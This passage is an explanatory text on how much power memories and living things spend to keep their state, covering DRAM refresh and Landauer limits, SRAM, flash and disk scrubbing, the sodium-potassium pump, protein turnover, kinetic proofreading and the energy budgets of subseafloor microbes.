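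That division depends on the design and the number of dimensions. When Stahl and colleagues built Toom's rule from their general recipe, which includes couplings that favour disagreement, the grid stored a bit only while the baths were at different temperatures. In one dimension, where local systems at equilibrium can't protect a bit against noise, the memory itself also depends on the power supply.

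### How much power the robustness takes

According to Stahl and colleagues, their ratchet produces entropy through heat flow for as long as it runs. They do not determine how much entropy it must produce to protect a given number of bits for a given time. Drechsler and colleagues prove that Toom's rule can protect a qubit in a four-dimensional code, but they do not calculate the power this requires.

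Landauer's principle gives a rough minimum for the power an ideal grid needs to run Toom's rule. Suppose both values of a cell have the same energy and noise flips one cell in a thousand between updates. The noise adds about 0.011 bits of entropy per cell, and removing that entropy takes at least 0.008 kT of energy per cell per update. A grid of a million cells updated a billion times a second would need at least 3 × 10⁻⁸ watts at 300 kelvin to protect one bit.

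This minimum power grows with the number of cells, and so with the square of the grid's width, while the lifetime grows exponentially with the width. The power therefore rises only as the square of the logarithm of the lifetime. If shielding can remove the bias instead, an ordinary magnet can hold the same bit without power.

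## What do computer memories spend to keep their contents?

A computer keeps the data it is working on in memories that need power to retain it. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the computer's main memory, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor that leaks. Static random-access memory (SRAM), found inside processors, holds each bit in a loop of two powered circuits. The computer keeps its files in memories that retain data without power, such as flash, which traps electrons behind an insulator, and magnetic disks, which store bits in the direction their grains are magnetized. The powers in this table are rough, and the rest of the section explains where they come from.

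| Memory | How long a bit lasts without power | Power per bit to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM | Only 32 milliseconds guaranteed | About 6 × 10⁻¹² W for an idle chip |
| SRAM | A small fraction of a second | 10⁻¹¹ W or more |
| Flash | At least a year at 30 °C in a worn consumer drive | None, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ W if rewritten once a year |
| Magnetic disk | Ten years by design | None, or 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ W if read in full once a month |

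### Refreshing a leaking charge

A DRAM cell has one capacitor and one transistor. The transistor works as a switch between the capacitor and a wire called the bitline, which many cells share. A charged capacitor stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. The switch leaks a little even when it is off, so the capacitor's voltage slowly drifts towards a level that doesn't depend on the stored value. To refresh a row of cells, the chip does the following:

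1. It sets the bitlines halfway between the voltages for 0 and 1.
2. It switches on the transistors in the row. Each cell shares its charge with its bitline and moves the bitline's voltage slightly up or down.
3. A sense amplifier on each bitline detects the direction of the change and drives the bitline to the full voltage for that value, which also refills or empties the cell.
4. It switches the transistors off and returns the bitlines to the halfway voltage.

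Micron's *16Gb DDR5 SDRAM Addendum* (2025), the data sheet for a current memory chip, requires 8,192 refresh commands every 32 milliseconds at temperatures up to 85 °C, or one every 3.9 microseconds. In the version with 32 banks of 65,536 rows, each command must restore eight rows per bank, about 2.1 million cells in total. The cells leak charge faster when hot, so the interval halves above 85 °C, and automotive chips refresh four times as often at 105 °C. Micron's *16Gb DDR4 SDRAM* (2021), the data sheet for the previous generation, allows 64 milliseconds at up to 85 °C.

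The chip runs at 1.1 volts. The data sheet does not give the capacitance of a cell, but 10 femtofarads is a typical value for recent DRAM. A full cell then stores

½CV² = ½ × 10⁻¹⁴ F × (1.1 V)² = 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ J

Supplying this energy once every 32 milliseconds takes 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ watts per bit, or about 3 milliwatts for the chip's 17 billion bits.

Landauer's principle applies to step 4. The sense amplifier holds a copy of the bit, and the chip erases this copy without using the one in the cell, so it must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, one erasure every 32 milliseconds releases heat at an average rate of at least 9 × 10⁻²⁰ watts. The energy that goes into the cell is about 2.1 million times this minimum.

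### Where the factor of two million comes from

Very little of the gap is needed to overcome thermal noise, which makes the voltage on a 10-femtofarad capacitor fluctuate by √(kT/C), or 0.64 millivolts. If a cell's voltage differed from the midpoint by ten times that amount, noise would almost never make it look like the opposite value. The corresponding energy, ½C times the square of the difference, is only 50 kT. A real cell's voltage differs from the midpoint by 550 millivolts, which corresponds to 365,000 kT.

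Reading the cell requires the larger voltage. A bitline has several times the capacitance of a cell, and at a ratio of five, a full cell moves the bitline by only about 90 millivolts. The sense amplifier has to detect this change quickly, even though its transistors are never perfectly matched and neighbouring wires are switching. Fast charging also wastes energy. Charging a capacitor from zero with a fixed-voltage supply loses as much energy to heat as the capacitor stores, whatever the resistance of the wire. Raising the supply voltage gradually would reduce the loss but take longer.

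Most refreshes happen long before they are necessary. The interval has to be short enough for the leakiest cells at the highest permitted temperature, while a typical cell at a moderate temperature holds its charge for seconds. Step 2 still disturbs the charge in every cell, so the chip has to restore even those that have hardly leaked.

The Landauer bound is also too low to be the minimum for a cell that leaks. Holding a state requires supplying free energy at least as fast as the state would lose it if left alone. For a full capacitor, that rate is the leakage current times the voltage. If a cell's voltage decays with a time constant of ten seconds, the minimum is CV²/10 s, or 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts. That is more than 10,000 times the Landauer figure, but less than a hundredth of the power used to refresh the cell. The minimum depends on the leakage rather than on the amount of information stored,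 so a switch that leaks less would lower it.

### How much of a memory's power goes into refresh

The energy stored in the cells is only part of what a chip uses. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, measured the current in 36 chips of HBM2, a type of DRAM that stacks several layers of memory and sits next to processors for AI and scientific computing. Each chip held 8 gigabytes and ran at 1.2 volts. They ran each operation repeatedly for half an hour, until the temperature had settled, and averaged the current over the last minute:

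| Operation | Average current |
|---|---|
| Idle, with no refresh commands | 273 mA |
| Refresh, at the highest permitted rate | 697 mA |
| Write, at the highest permitted rate | 1,982 mA |
| Read, at the highest permitted rate | 2,881 mA |

In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), reading takes about four times as much current as continuous refresh because the chip must send data through long internal wires and out to the processor. In the ordinary flat DRAM chips that an earlier study measured, refresh drew more current than any other operation. HBM moves far more data at once, but its refresh current depends mainly on the number of cells.

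In normal use, a chip spends about 9 percent of its time refreshing if each refresh command takes 350 nanoseconds and one is due every 3.9 microseconds. The extra 424 milliamperes drawn during refresh then average 38 milliamperes over time, or 12 percent of the current in an idle chip that keeps its data. The test used only the first four of the chip's eight layers, so the share could be as high as 22 percent if refreshing the other four draws the same extra current. In a busy chip, refresh accounts for only a few percent of the current.

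By the same estimate, refresh takes roughly one picowatt per bit. Each refresh uses several times the energy stored in the cells because it also has to charge the bitlines. Idle current for the clock, control circuits and leakage adds nearly five picowatts per bit. An idle chip therefore uses about 60 million times the Landauer figure to keep its data, and most of that power doesn't go into restoring charge.

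### Refreshing less often

If software needs only part of a memory's contents, the chip can let the rest decay. Micron's DDR5 chip supports this with partial-array self refresh, which restores only selected regions while the computer sleeps.

Error-correcting codes let the whole memory be refreshed less often, because they can repair the few cells that fade early. Without a code, a 16-gigabit chip averages less than one faded cell per refresh interval only if each cell fails with a probability below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Adding eight check bits to every 64 bits of data lets the chip repair one error per group. The chip then loses data only when at least two cells in the same group fail, so the permitted probability rises to about 10⁻⁶, some 20,000 times as high.

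The check bits need refreshing as well, and every read has to pass through a decoder. *Reducing Power Consumption of Embedded Dynamic Memories with ECCs* (2026) therefore chooses the code and the refresh interval together, for dynamic memory built into processors. For each code, it finds the longest acceptable interval, then adds up the power for refresh, for reading and writing, and for the code's own circuits. It then selects the option with the lowest total, which may be no code at all. A strong code suits a memory that is mostly idle, because in a busy one the decoder runs so often that it can use more power than the longer interval saves.

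Repeatedly activating one row of cells also disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and can flip their bits, an effect known as RowHammer. Chips guard against this with extra refreshes of the neighbouring rows. Micron's DDR5 chip can count the activations of each row, and on command it refreshes the two adjacent rows and, less often, rows up to four away.

This protection takes a lot of energy if the cells are very sensitive. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) simulated chips in which 1,000 activations are enough to flip a neighbouring bit. Counting activations for each row increased the memory's energy use by 18.5 percent, and a simpler scheme without per-row counts increased it by 3.2 percent. For a threshold of 20 activations, the increases were 13-fold and fourfold. Much of the counting scheme's extra energy probably comes from the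 slower operation that counting requires, since without the slowdown the increase at 1,000 activations was only 0.001 percent. *Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Refresh Latency* (2025) explores ending each preventive refresh before the cell is fully charged. This reduces the energy per refresh, but the total also depends on how many refreshes the rows then need.

### The least energy a refresh can use

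Chiuchiù and colleagues asked how little energy refresh could take in principle. Their model bit is a particle in one of two wells separated by a barrier of 8 kT. In equilibrium within its well, the particle's position has a spread σ_w. A refresh squeezes the distribution to a smaller spread σ_i, after which it widens again with a relaxation time τ_w. If the spread has grown to σ_f by the time of the next refresh, squeezing it back takes at least

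kT ln(σ_f/σ_i)

Halving the spread therefore takes kT ln 2, the same as erasing a bit.

If the particle has already crossed into the other well, the refresh squeezes it there and preserves the wrong value, so refreshing does not correct errors. If t_R is the refresh interval and P₀ is the chance of a crossing between two refreshes, the chance of losing the bit within a time t is 1 − (1 − P₀)^(t/t_R). Storing a bit for a long time or with a low risk of loss therefore requires frequent refreshes, a narrow spread, or both.

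The experiment that tested the energy formula used a flexible cantilever 200 micrometres long with a tiny magnet glued to its tip. It stood in a vacuum at room temperature, and a laser tracked its thermal vibration. An electromagnet pushed against the tip, which made the cantilever effectively softer and widened its spread. The refresh consisted of gradually turning the electromagnet off, so that the cantilever stiffened and the spread narrowed, and then suddenly turning it on again. The work was averaged over about 500 trajectories for each duration of the procedure. The slower the procedure, the closer the average came to kT ln(σ_f/σ_i), and slow procedures matched the formula for several amounts of narrowing. The cantilever had only one potential well, so the experiment measured the energy needed to narrow a distribution and did not store a bit.

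From this formula, they conclude that preserving a bit for a finite time with a given risk of failure can take as little energy as one likes if the refreshes are frequent enough. Frequent refreshes reduce the energy only because each can be gentler and leave the spread closer to its equilibrium value. If each refresh squeezes the spread to half its equilibrium value, refreshing once per relaxation time takes at least 0.53 kT in that time, while refreshing ten times as often takes 1.26 kT.

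In the limit of zero energy, the refresh never stops and the memory is never free for use. This limit fits the earlier result that a state needs no upkeep if a designer can change its energies, because a well held permanently in a modified shape has its own equilibrium. The formula describes the distribution only by its width, so it leaves out any work needed to pull back the rare particles near the top of the barrier, which are the ones that lose the bit.

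A real refresh takes time, and the interval between refreshes can't be shorter than the refresh itself. Friction then adds to the minimum energy required, and in calculations, fast procedures need orders of magnitude more energy than the ideal.

Chiuchiù and colleagues also argue that no refresh strategy of this kind can preserve a bit forever. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle keeps the spread above zero, so there is always some chance of a crossing between refreshes. For a micromechanical memory with wells one nanometre apart, refreshed every 6.6 milliseconds, they calculate a maximum storage time of about 2 years if the permitted failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and about 200 years if it is 10⁻⁴. Both figures reflect the same constant failure rate, which corresponds to a mean life of about two million years. Error correction with three such bits would extend this to more than 10¹⁴ years, by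 the formula for three copies checked daily, if the bits failed independently.

### SRAM

An SRAM cell contains two inverters, circuits whose output is high when their input is low and low when it is high. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so one output stays high and the other low. This loop reverses small shifts in either voltage, so the cell needs no periodic refresh. In each inverter, one transistor connects the output to the high supply voltage and another connects it to the low one. The transistor that is switched off still leaks, so a small current flows through the cell constantly.

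Freitas, Proesmans and Esposito (2021), in *Reliability and entropy production in non-equilibrium electronic memories*, modelled this circuit electron by electron, with rates that obey thermodynamics. The supply voltages are +V and −V. In the simplest case, with ideal, identical transistors, the stable output voltages are

V + V_T ln(½ ± √(¼ − exp(−2V/V_T)))

where V_T is kT divided by the electron's charge, about 26 millivolts at room temperature. The expression under the root is positive only if V exceeds V_T ln 2, or about 18 millivolts. Below that supply voltage, the circuit has a single resting state and can't store a bit. Above it there are two. Since the supplies lie on either side of zero, the minimum voltage across the whole cell is about 36 millivolts.

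Just above the threshold, noise flips the cell often. At higher voltages the rate of errors falls roughly as

exp(−(2/(n+2)) CV²/kT)

where C is the capacitance at each output and n, which is 1 for an ideal transistor, describes how sharply the transistor switches. CV²/kT here plays the part that the barrier height plays in the Arrhenius law, except that the barrier exists only while the power is on. In this model, the leakage current stays constant once the cell can store a bit, so the dissipated power is proportional to V. The error rate therefore falls exponentially with the square of the dissipation. Doubling the power makes the exponent four times as large, so an error rate that was suppressed by a factor of e³⁰, or 10¹³, is suppressed by e¹²⁰, or 10⁵².

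Freitas and colleagues checked their full calculation against simulations. Their estimate is always somewhat higher than the true error rate but changes with voltage in the same way. The simple exponential with a fixed prefactor overestimates errors at low voltage and underestimates them at high voltage. Freitas and Esposito (2022) prove a more general limit for large systems in *Emergent second law for non-equilibrium steady states*. If a circuit produces entropy Σ while relaxing from one state to another, the second state can be at most exp(Σ/k) times as likely as the first in the long run. So for a memory's stored values to be far more likely than the states between them, the memory has to produce enough entropy as it settles.

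If thermal noise were the only constraint, memory cells could run at very low voltages. With 50 attofarads, among the smallest capacitances manufacturers achieve, an exponent of 60 requires a V of only about 90 millivolts. A cell with 0.7 volts across it has an exponent of nearly 1,000. Designers use the higher voltages because transistors vary, low-voltage circuits are slow, and radiation can deliver far more charge than thermal noise does.

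Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, compared erasing a bit in simulated DRAM and SRAM cells. In DRAM, the slowest erasure produced the least heat. The heat levelled off at about CV²/4, where V is the full voltage across the cell. For their small model capacitor at V = 3V_T, this is about 22 kT, more than 30 times the Landauer bound. The excess arises because the same procedure has to erase both values, so it first partly charges a cell that was already empty. Chen and Limmer considered only times much shorter than the refresh interval and left out the energy used to refresh DRAM.

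Research on SRAM has found that erasing a bit too slowly wastes energy. Current leaking through the inverters produces housekeeping heat for as long as the cell is on, so as erasure slows, the total heat first falls and then rises without limit. The best duration is just long enough to erase the bit reliably.

The two SRAM models differ on how the power needed to hold a bit depends on voltage. Chen and Limmer's cell can store a bit only above about 2.5 V_T, or 65 millivolts across the cell. It leaks less as the voltage rises, because the energy an electron needs to pass through a transistor rises with the supply voltage. Freitas and colleagues treat the transistor's threshold as fixed, so the power in their model grows with the voltage. In both models, holding the bit takes power for as long as the cell is on.

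Real cells use far more than either model's minimum. A cell designed for low standby power might leak ten picoamperes at one volt, which dissipates 10⁻¹¹ watts, or more than two billion kT per second. Cells in fast processors leak more. By this estimate, SRAM uses at least as much power per bit as idle DRAM, even though SRAM never needs refreshing.

### Flash and magnetic disks

A flash cell also stores charge, but on a layer completely surrounded by insulation. To write or erase the cell, the chip applies a high voltage that makes electrons tunnel through the insulation. The stored electrons then stay in place for years without power. Each write damages the insulation a little, so a worn cell leaks faster than a new one. Heat also speeds up leakage, and cells that store three or four bits as 8 or 16 charge levels can tolerate less leakage.

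JEDEC, which sets industry standards for memory chips, requires a consumer solid-state drive that has used up its rated number of writes to keep its data for one year without power at 30 °C. For enterprise drives, which see heavier use and usually stay switched on, the requirement is three months at 40 °C. A lightly used drive normally keeps its data much longer.

Rewriting the data once a year would let a flash archive last beyond these limits, as long as the drive itself survives. A drive that draws 5 watts while writing a gigabyte per second uses about 0.6 nanojoules per bit. Spread over a year, this averages 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts per bit, about 300,000 times less than an idle DRAM chip uses per bit. Writing a bit to flash takes much more energy than refreshing one in DRAM, but DRAM has to be refreshed a billion times a year.

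Magnetic disks can hold their data for ten years without power, but many stay on so that the data are available immediately. A 20-terabyte disk that draws 5 watts while idle uses about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts per bit. Almost all of that power keeps the platters spinning and the electronics running.

### Scrubbing

A DRAM refresh restores whatever value it reads, so if radiation has flipped a bit, the refresh writes the wrong value back at full strength. Repairing such errors requires scrubbing, in which the memory periodically reads its data, checks them against an error-correcting code and writes back any corrections. Micron's DDR5 chip has both the code and scrubbing built in.

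Scrubbing can be far less frequent than refresh, because it only has to correct an error before a second one occurs in the same group of bits. The target in the DDR5 standard is one complete pass a day, during which the chip refreshes each cell 2.7 million times. A read takes more current than a refresh, but the daily pass still adds almost nothing to the chip's power use.

Disks and solid-state drives need scrubbing because a damaged sector may go unnoticed for years if nobody reads it. A storage system can rebuild the sector from copies or check data on other drives, but only if those are still intact. Reading all of a 20-terabyte disk at 250 megabytes per second takes about 22 hours. If the disk draws 7 watts while reading and stays off the rest of the time, a monthly pass averages 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts per bit. This is less than a twentieth of what the disk would use if it kept spinning,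 though frequent starts and stops also wear it.

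## What do living things spend to stay as they are?

A resting adult uses about 80 watts, most of it to stay much the same from one day to the next. Like a DRAM chip, the body starts to drift towards equilibrium as soon as its energy supply stops. In *What is Life?*, Schrödinger (1944) argued that an organism stays alive by getting rid of the entropy it inevitably produces. He concluded that organisms feed on "negative entropy", the order in their food. He reasoned that they can't need food for its material, because any nitrogen atom is as good as any other, or for its energy, because an adult's energy content stays constant.

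Other physicists objected, and Schrödinger added a note saying that he would have used free energy if he had been writing for physicists. He also took back his dismissal of food's energy content. Francis Simon had pointed out that the argument couldn't explain why people eat organic compounds rather than charcoal or diamond, which are also highly ordered when considered together with the oxygen needed to burn them. Schrödinger now wrote that energy matters because the body gives off heat, which carries the entropy away.

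Figures for glucose support the correction. Burning one mole at 25 °C makes 2,880 kilojoules of free energy available. Of this, 2,803 kilojoules can leave as heat, and only 77 kilojoules comes from the higher entropy of the carbon dioxide and water. The order in the food therefore accounts for less than 3 percent of the free energy. In terms of free energy, the claim is that an organism in a steady state must take in free energy as fast as its processes use it and pass the resulting entropy to its surroundings. A person giving off 80 watts in a room at 20 °C adds 0.27 joules per kelvin to the room's entropy every second, while the body's entropy stays constant.

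### Homeostasis

Unlike a museum skeleton, which keeps the same material, a living skeleton keeps its shape while cells dissolve and rebuild roughly a tenth of it each year. Physiologists call this kind of stability homeostasis. The body holds a variable, such as its temperature or the salt content of its blood, near a set point while its material is replaced.

Protein turnover can be very fast. Kempes, van Bodegom and colleagues (2017), in *Drivers of Bacterial Maintenance and Minimal Energy Requirements*, cite an average protein half-life of 23 hours in growing *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a very small bacterium. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand of the original molecules remain after ten days. The cell can keep replacing its proteins as long as the genes for them last, or it repairs and copies those genes accurately.

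### The energy budget of a resting mammal

Animals get most of their usable energy from mitochondria, small bodies inside the cell that burn food with oxygen. Mitochondria use this energy to pump protons across a membrane, and the protons drive the production of ATP, the cell's chemical fuel, as they flow back. Some protons leak back without making any ATP, and their energy becomes heat.

Rolfe and Brown (1997), in *Cellular energy utilization and molecular origin of standard metabolic rate in mammals*, estimated how much of a resting mammal's oxygen each process uses. Mitochondria take about 90 percent, of which a fifth goes to the proton leak and the rest to making ATP. The table converts each process's share of the ATP into a share of the total and applies it to a person using 80 watts.

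| Process | Share of oxygen use | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Protein synthesis | 18–22% | 14–17 W |
| Proton leak | 18% | 14 W |
| Sodium-potassium pump | 14–20% | 11–16 W |
| Oxygen use outside the mitochondria | 10% | 8 W |
| Making glucose | 5–7% | 4–6 W |
| Calcium pump | 3–6% | 2–5 W |
| Muscle proteins | 1–6% | 1–5 W |
| Making urea | 2% | 2 W |
| Other uses of ATP, including making RNA | 9–29% | 7–23 W |

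*Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* estimates that the proton leak accounts for 15 to 50 percent of resting oxygen use, and reports that its share in muscle drops sharply as the metabolic rate rises. According to *Mitochondrial uncoupling, energy substrate utilization, and brown adipose tissue as therapeutic targets*, the purpose of the leak is still poorly understood.

### One cycle of the sodium-potassium pump

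Animal cells contain much less sodium and much more potassium than the fluid around them. Both ions leak through channels in the cell membrane, and a protein called the sodium-potassium pump returns them. One cycle has six steps:

1. The pump opens to the inside of the cell and binds three sodium ions.
2. An ATP molecule transfers a phosphate group to the pump, and the remainder leaves as ADP.
3. The pump changes shape, opens to the outside and releases the sodium.
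4. Two potassium ions from outside bind to the pump.
5. The phosphate comes off, and the pump closes around the potassium.
6. Another ATP binds, ready for the next cycle, and the pump opens inwards and releases the potassium.

Each cycle of the sodium-potassium pump uses one ATP to move three sodium ions out of the cell and two potassium ions in. The work required depends on the ion concentrations and the voltage across the membrane. In a typical cell, sodium is about 12 times as concentrated outside as inside, potassium is about 35 times as concentrated inside as outside, and the inside is 70 millivolts negative. Moving each sodium ion out then takes 5.1 kT and moving each potassium ion in takes 0.9 kT, so moving all five takes about 17 kT. One ATP supplies roughly 19 to 23 kT in an animal cell, so at least three-quarters of its free energy is stored in the concentration differences.

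The pump thus uses close to the minimum energy needed to offset the leaks, whereas refreshing a DRAM cell takes more than a hundred times the minimum for its leak. A living cell could use less energy only by leaking less. If its membrane let no ions through, the difference in concentrations would last without power, like a gas behind an intact wall. But nerves and muscles need the channels that let ions through. A nerve fires by letting sodium rush in, which works only if the cell has already pumped sodium out.

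Pumping also keeps an animal cell from bursting. The cell contains proteins and other large molecules that can't leave, so without the pump, salt and water would keep flowing in.

### Body heat

Nearly all the energy in the table ends up as heat, so at a comfortable room temperature the body's warmth is a by-product of the other processes. The body produces extra heat only in the cold, for instance by shivering. An ideal heat pump could keep a body at 37 °C in a room at 20 °C with much less power. The minimum is the heat loss of 80 watts times the temperature difference, divided by the body's absolute temperature, or 80 × 17/310 ≈ 4.4 watts.

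Mammals are warm partly because their cells waste energy. *Contribution of anaerobic energy expenditure to whole body thermogenesis* reports that mammalian cell membranes leak ions several times as fast as those of reptiles, so the pumps that move the ions back have to work harder. The resulting heat lets a mammal be active on a cold night.

### Replacing proteins and repairing DNA

Kempes and colleagues calculate the upkeep of a cell's proteins by multiplying the number of proteins, the rate at which they break down and the energy needed to make a new one. An average bacterial protein has 308 amino acids, and adding each one takes about four ATP, so making the whole chain takes 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or about 24,000 kT. The bonds between the amino acids hold only a few kT each, so most of the energy goes into assembling the correct sequence at a useful speed.

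Proteins last far longer outside cells. Kempes and colleagues cite a half-life of about 20,000 years, nearly eight million times the 23-hour average in *Mycoplasma*. Replacing a million average proteins as they break down takes about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts at the *Mycoplasma* rate, but only 1 × 10⁻²² watts at the slower rate. Some of the difference comes from damage that metabolism causes, and some from cells destroying proteins they no longer need when conditions change. Measurements of turnover don't separate these two causes.

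Chaperones, the proteins whose minimum power use Horowitz and colleagues calculated, save some of this energy by helping misfolded proteins refold. GroEL, a barrel-shaped bacterial chaperone, uses seven ATP molecules per attempt. Ten attempts use 70, while making a new protein takes more than 1,200.

DNA repair probably uses very little energy. Suppose a human cell suffers 100,000 lesions a day, towards the upper end of common estimates, and each repair uses 100 ATP. The total is ten million ATP a day, while an average cell in a resting person uses about a trillion. Even if repair used a hundred times more, it would take only 0.1 percent of the cell's ATP. This estimate leaves out the energy for making the repair enzymes, which is counted under protein synthesis.

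### Maintenance energy in bacteria

Microbiologists separate upkeep from growth with a method that John Pirt introduced in 1965. He treated a culture's consumption of food as the sum of two parts:

q = μ/Y + m

Here q is the food each gram of cells uses per hour, μ is the growth rate, Y is the mass of new cells per unit of food, and m is the maintenance energy. To measure m, researchers grow cells in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of food and an equal outflow of culture. The flow rate sets the growth rate. They measure q at several growth rates, draw a straight line through the results and extend it to zero growth, where q equals m.

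*Quantitative Physiology and Proteome Adaptations of Bifidobacterium breve NRBB57* measured consumption in units of ATP for a gut bacterium. The fit gave 16.7 grams of new cells per mole of ATP and a maintenance energy of 3.3 millimoles of ATP per gram per hour, with an error of nearly a quarter. At the fastest growth rate tested, upkeep took about 12 percent of the ATP, and at the slowest 69 percent:

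| Growth rate per hour | ATP for growth (mmol per gram per hour) | ATP for upkeep | Share for upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 23.9 | 3.3 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 36% |
| 0.025 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 69% |

Extending the line to zero growth has two weaknesses, which *Maintenance-energy requirements and robustness of Saccharomyces cerevisiae* sets out for baker's yeast. Fast-growing cells use so little of their food for upkeep that small measurement errors have a large effect on m. The method also assumes that m stays the same at every growth rate. Chemostats can't test this assumption directly because a pump can't deliver and mix in extremely small amounts of medium, as *Microbial Growth under Limiting Conditions* explains.

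A retentostat avoids this problem with a filter that keeps the cells in while liquid flows out. Cells accumulate until the food supply covers little more than upkeep. In the gut bacterium, upkeep then fell to less than a third of the chemostat figure. *Pichia pastoris Exhibits High Viability and a Low Maintenance Energy Requirement* reports a threefold drop in another yeast, whose cells by then took more than 38 days to double. *Defining lower limits of biodegradation* describes a soil bacterium that put 97 percent of its energy into upkeep while more than 99 percent of its cells were alive.

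Pirt's m is therefore the upkeep of a cell that is ready to grow. Kempes and colleagues distinguish it from the basal power requirement, the minimum needed to keep a cell alive, which they estimate is about a thousand times lower for the same cell volume. They also find that total metabolism rises with volume more steeply than upkeep does, so smaller cells have a smaller share left for growth. The two trends meet at a diameter of about 0.15 micrometres, slightly below the size of the smallest known bacteria.

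### Kinetic proofreading

A cell that keeps replacing its parts has to copy its instructions accurately. According to *Many Will Enter, Few Will Win* (2025), a ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would need an error rate below about 0.2 percent to make a 300-amino-acid chain without mistakes even half the time.

An enzyme that copies DNA distinguishes right building blocks from wrong ones by how tightly they bind. At equilibrium, a difference in binding energy of Δ means the error rate can be no lower than about exp(−Δ/kT). *Moving boundaries* (2024), an account of the physicist John Hopfield's work, gives an equilibrium error rate of about one in 10,000 for DNA, while cells make only about one error in 100 million. Copying the 6.4 billion letters in a human cell would produce about 640,000 errors at the equilibrium rate and 64 at the rate cells achieve.

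Hopfield and Jacques Ninio independently explained the gap in the 1970s with a mechanism called kinetic proofreading. The enzyme tests the same difference in binding twice:

1. A building block binds to the enzyme. A wrong one usually falls off quickly.
2. If it stays long enough, the enzyme uses a fuel molecule such as ATP to move the complex into a second state. The fuel makes the reverse step very unlikely.
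3. In the second state the block can fall off again, and a wrong one again usually does.
4. If it is still there after this second delay, the enzyme adds it to the chain.

*Cramer-Rao Inequality Generalizes the Equilibrium Energy Fluctuation-Response Relation to Nonequilibrium Steady States* (2026) describes the simplest version as a network of five states: the free enzyme, and the enzyme with a right or wrong block before and after the fuel step. The fuel step makes blocks reach the later state mainly through the first test. Without fuel, every step happens as often as its reverse. Wrong blocks then also enter the later state directly from solution, and the error rate returns to its equilibrium value.

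Suppose a right block falls off at rate k in either state, a wrong one falls off 10,000 times as fast, and any block that stays moves forward at rate m. A right block passes each test with probability m/(m + k), and a wrong one with probability m/(m + 10,000k). If right and wrong blocks arrive equally often, the error rates are:

| Forward rate m | Errors after one test | Errors after two tests | Fuel molecules per right block added |
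|---|---|---|---|
| 10k | 1 in 910 | 1 in 830,000 | 1.1 |
| k | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25 million | 2 |
| k/10 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 83 million | 11 |
| k/100 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 98 million | 101 |

More accurate copying is slower and uses more fuel, mainly because the second test also rejects correct blocks. Reducing k tenfold cuts the error rate to about a third but uses more than five times as much fuel.

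*Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics* (2026) gives the minimum work of proofreading as kT ln(ε_eq/ε), where ε_eq is the error rate at equilibrium and ε the rate achieved. Going from one error in 10,000 to one in 100 million takes at least 9.2 kT, less than half the free energy of one ATP. In the five-state network, this is the least free energy each fuel molecule must supply. It is less clear that the formula limits the average work per letter in every possible scheme, as the preprint proposes. A device that acted only on wrong letters would remove just 0.001 k of entropy per letter, so Landauer's principle would allow it to use far less work than the formula requires.

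*Many Will Enter, Few Will Win* reports that more tests lower the minimum energy needed for a given error rate, and that some of the ribosome's reaction rates seem tuned to use less energy. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* (2026) shows that making the wrong bound state less stable doesn't lower the error rate if wrong blocks still enter the chain as fast as before. Proofreading works through differences in the barriers between states. The paper also finds that real enzymes perform close to the best its theory allows.

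The minimum energy also grows logarithmically with accuracy when a cell keeps a sensor adjusted. Bacteria that swim towards food reset their receptors to the current background level so that they can detect the next change. By the steady-state bound, making a wrong setting ten times rarer adds about 2.3 kT to the minimum energy used in the time a receptor takes to drift.

### The lowest power that supports life

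Microbes under the seabed live on organic matter that sank thousands or millions of years ago. In *Widespread energy limitation to life in global subseafloor sediments*, Bradley, Arndt and colleagues (2020) estimated the power per cell by modelling how fast this matter breaks down worldwide, multiplying that rate by the free energy released, and dividing by the number of cells. The table compares their medians with the average for laboratory cultures in *Sources and Fluxes of Organic Carbon and Energy to Microorganisms*. The last column shows how many ATP molecules the power would make if cells captured all of it.

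| Cells | Power per cell | Equivalent in ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory cultures, upkeep only | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ W | 24,000 per second |
| Sediment with oxygen | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ W | 28 per second |
| Sediment where microbes use sulfate | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ W | 1.4 per second |
| Sediment where microbes make methane | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ W | One every 5 seconds |
| All sediment cells | 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ W | One every 2.4 seconds |

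At the overall median power, a cell that put all its power into making proteins would need over 90 years to make a million of them. Bradley and colleagues therefore think growth is unlikely in most of the seabed. When they varied their assumptions about decay rates, free energies and cell numbers, the median stayed between 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ and 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts.

*Cell-specific rates of sulfate reduction and fermentation in the sub-seafloor biosphere* reports a higher power, about 10⁻¹⁷ watts per cell, for sulfate-using microbes in sediment off Greenland. This is close to a hundred times the model's median for such cells, and the paper finds little decline with burial. Part of the gap could come from the cell counts, because averaging over all the cells in a sample understates what the active ones use if most are inactive. Current instruments cannot measure the power of a single buried cell. *Calorimetric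 measurement of energy and nutrient stimulation of microorganisms* detected no heat from microbes living deep under a continent, although they became active when fed amino acids.

Even these inactive cells probably need some power. *Microbial dormancy as an ecological and biogeochemical regulator on Earth* lists keeping the membrane intact and replacing enzymes among their needs, and says that the limits of dormancy are unknown. *Survival of the fewest* modelled sediment in the South Pacific, where microbes stay dormant for millions of years. Survival there depends on getting energy from buried organic matter, because a cell that has to consume its own material soon uses it up.

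### Spores, seeds and dried animals

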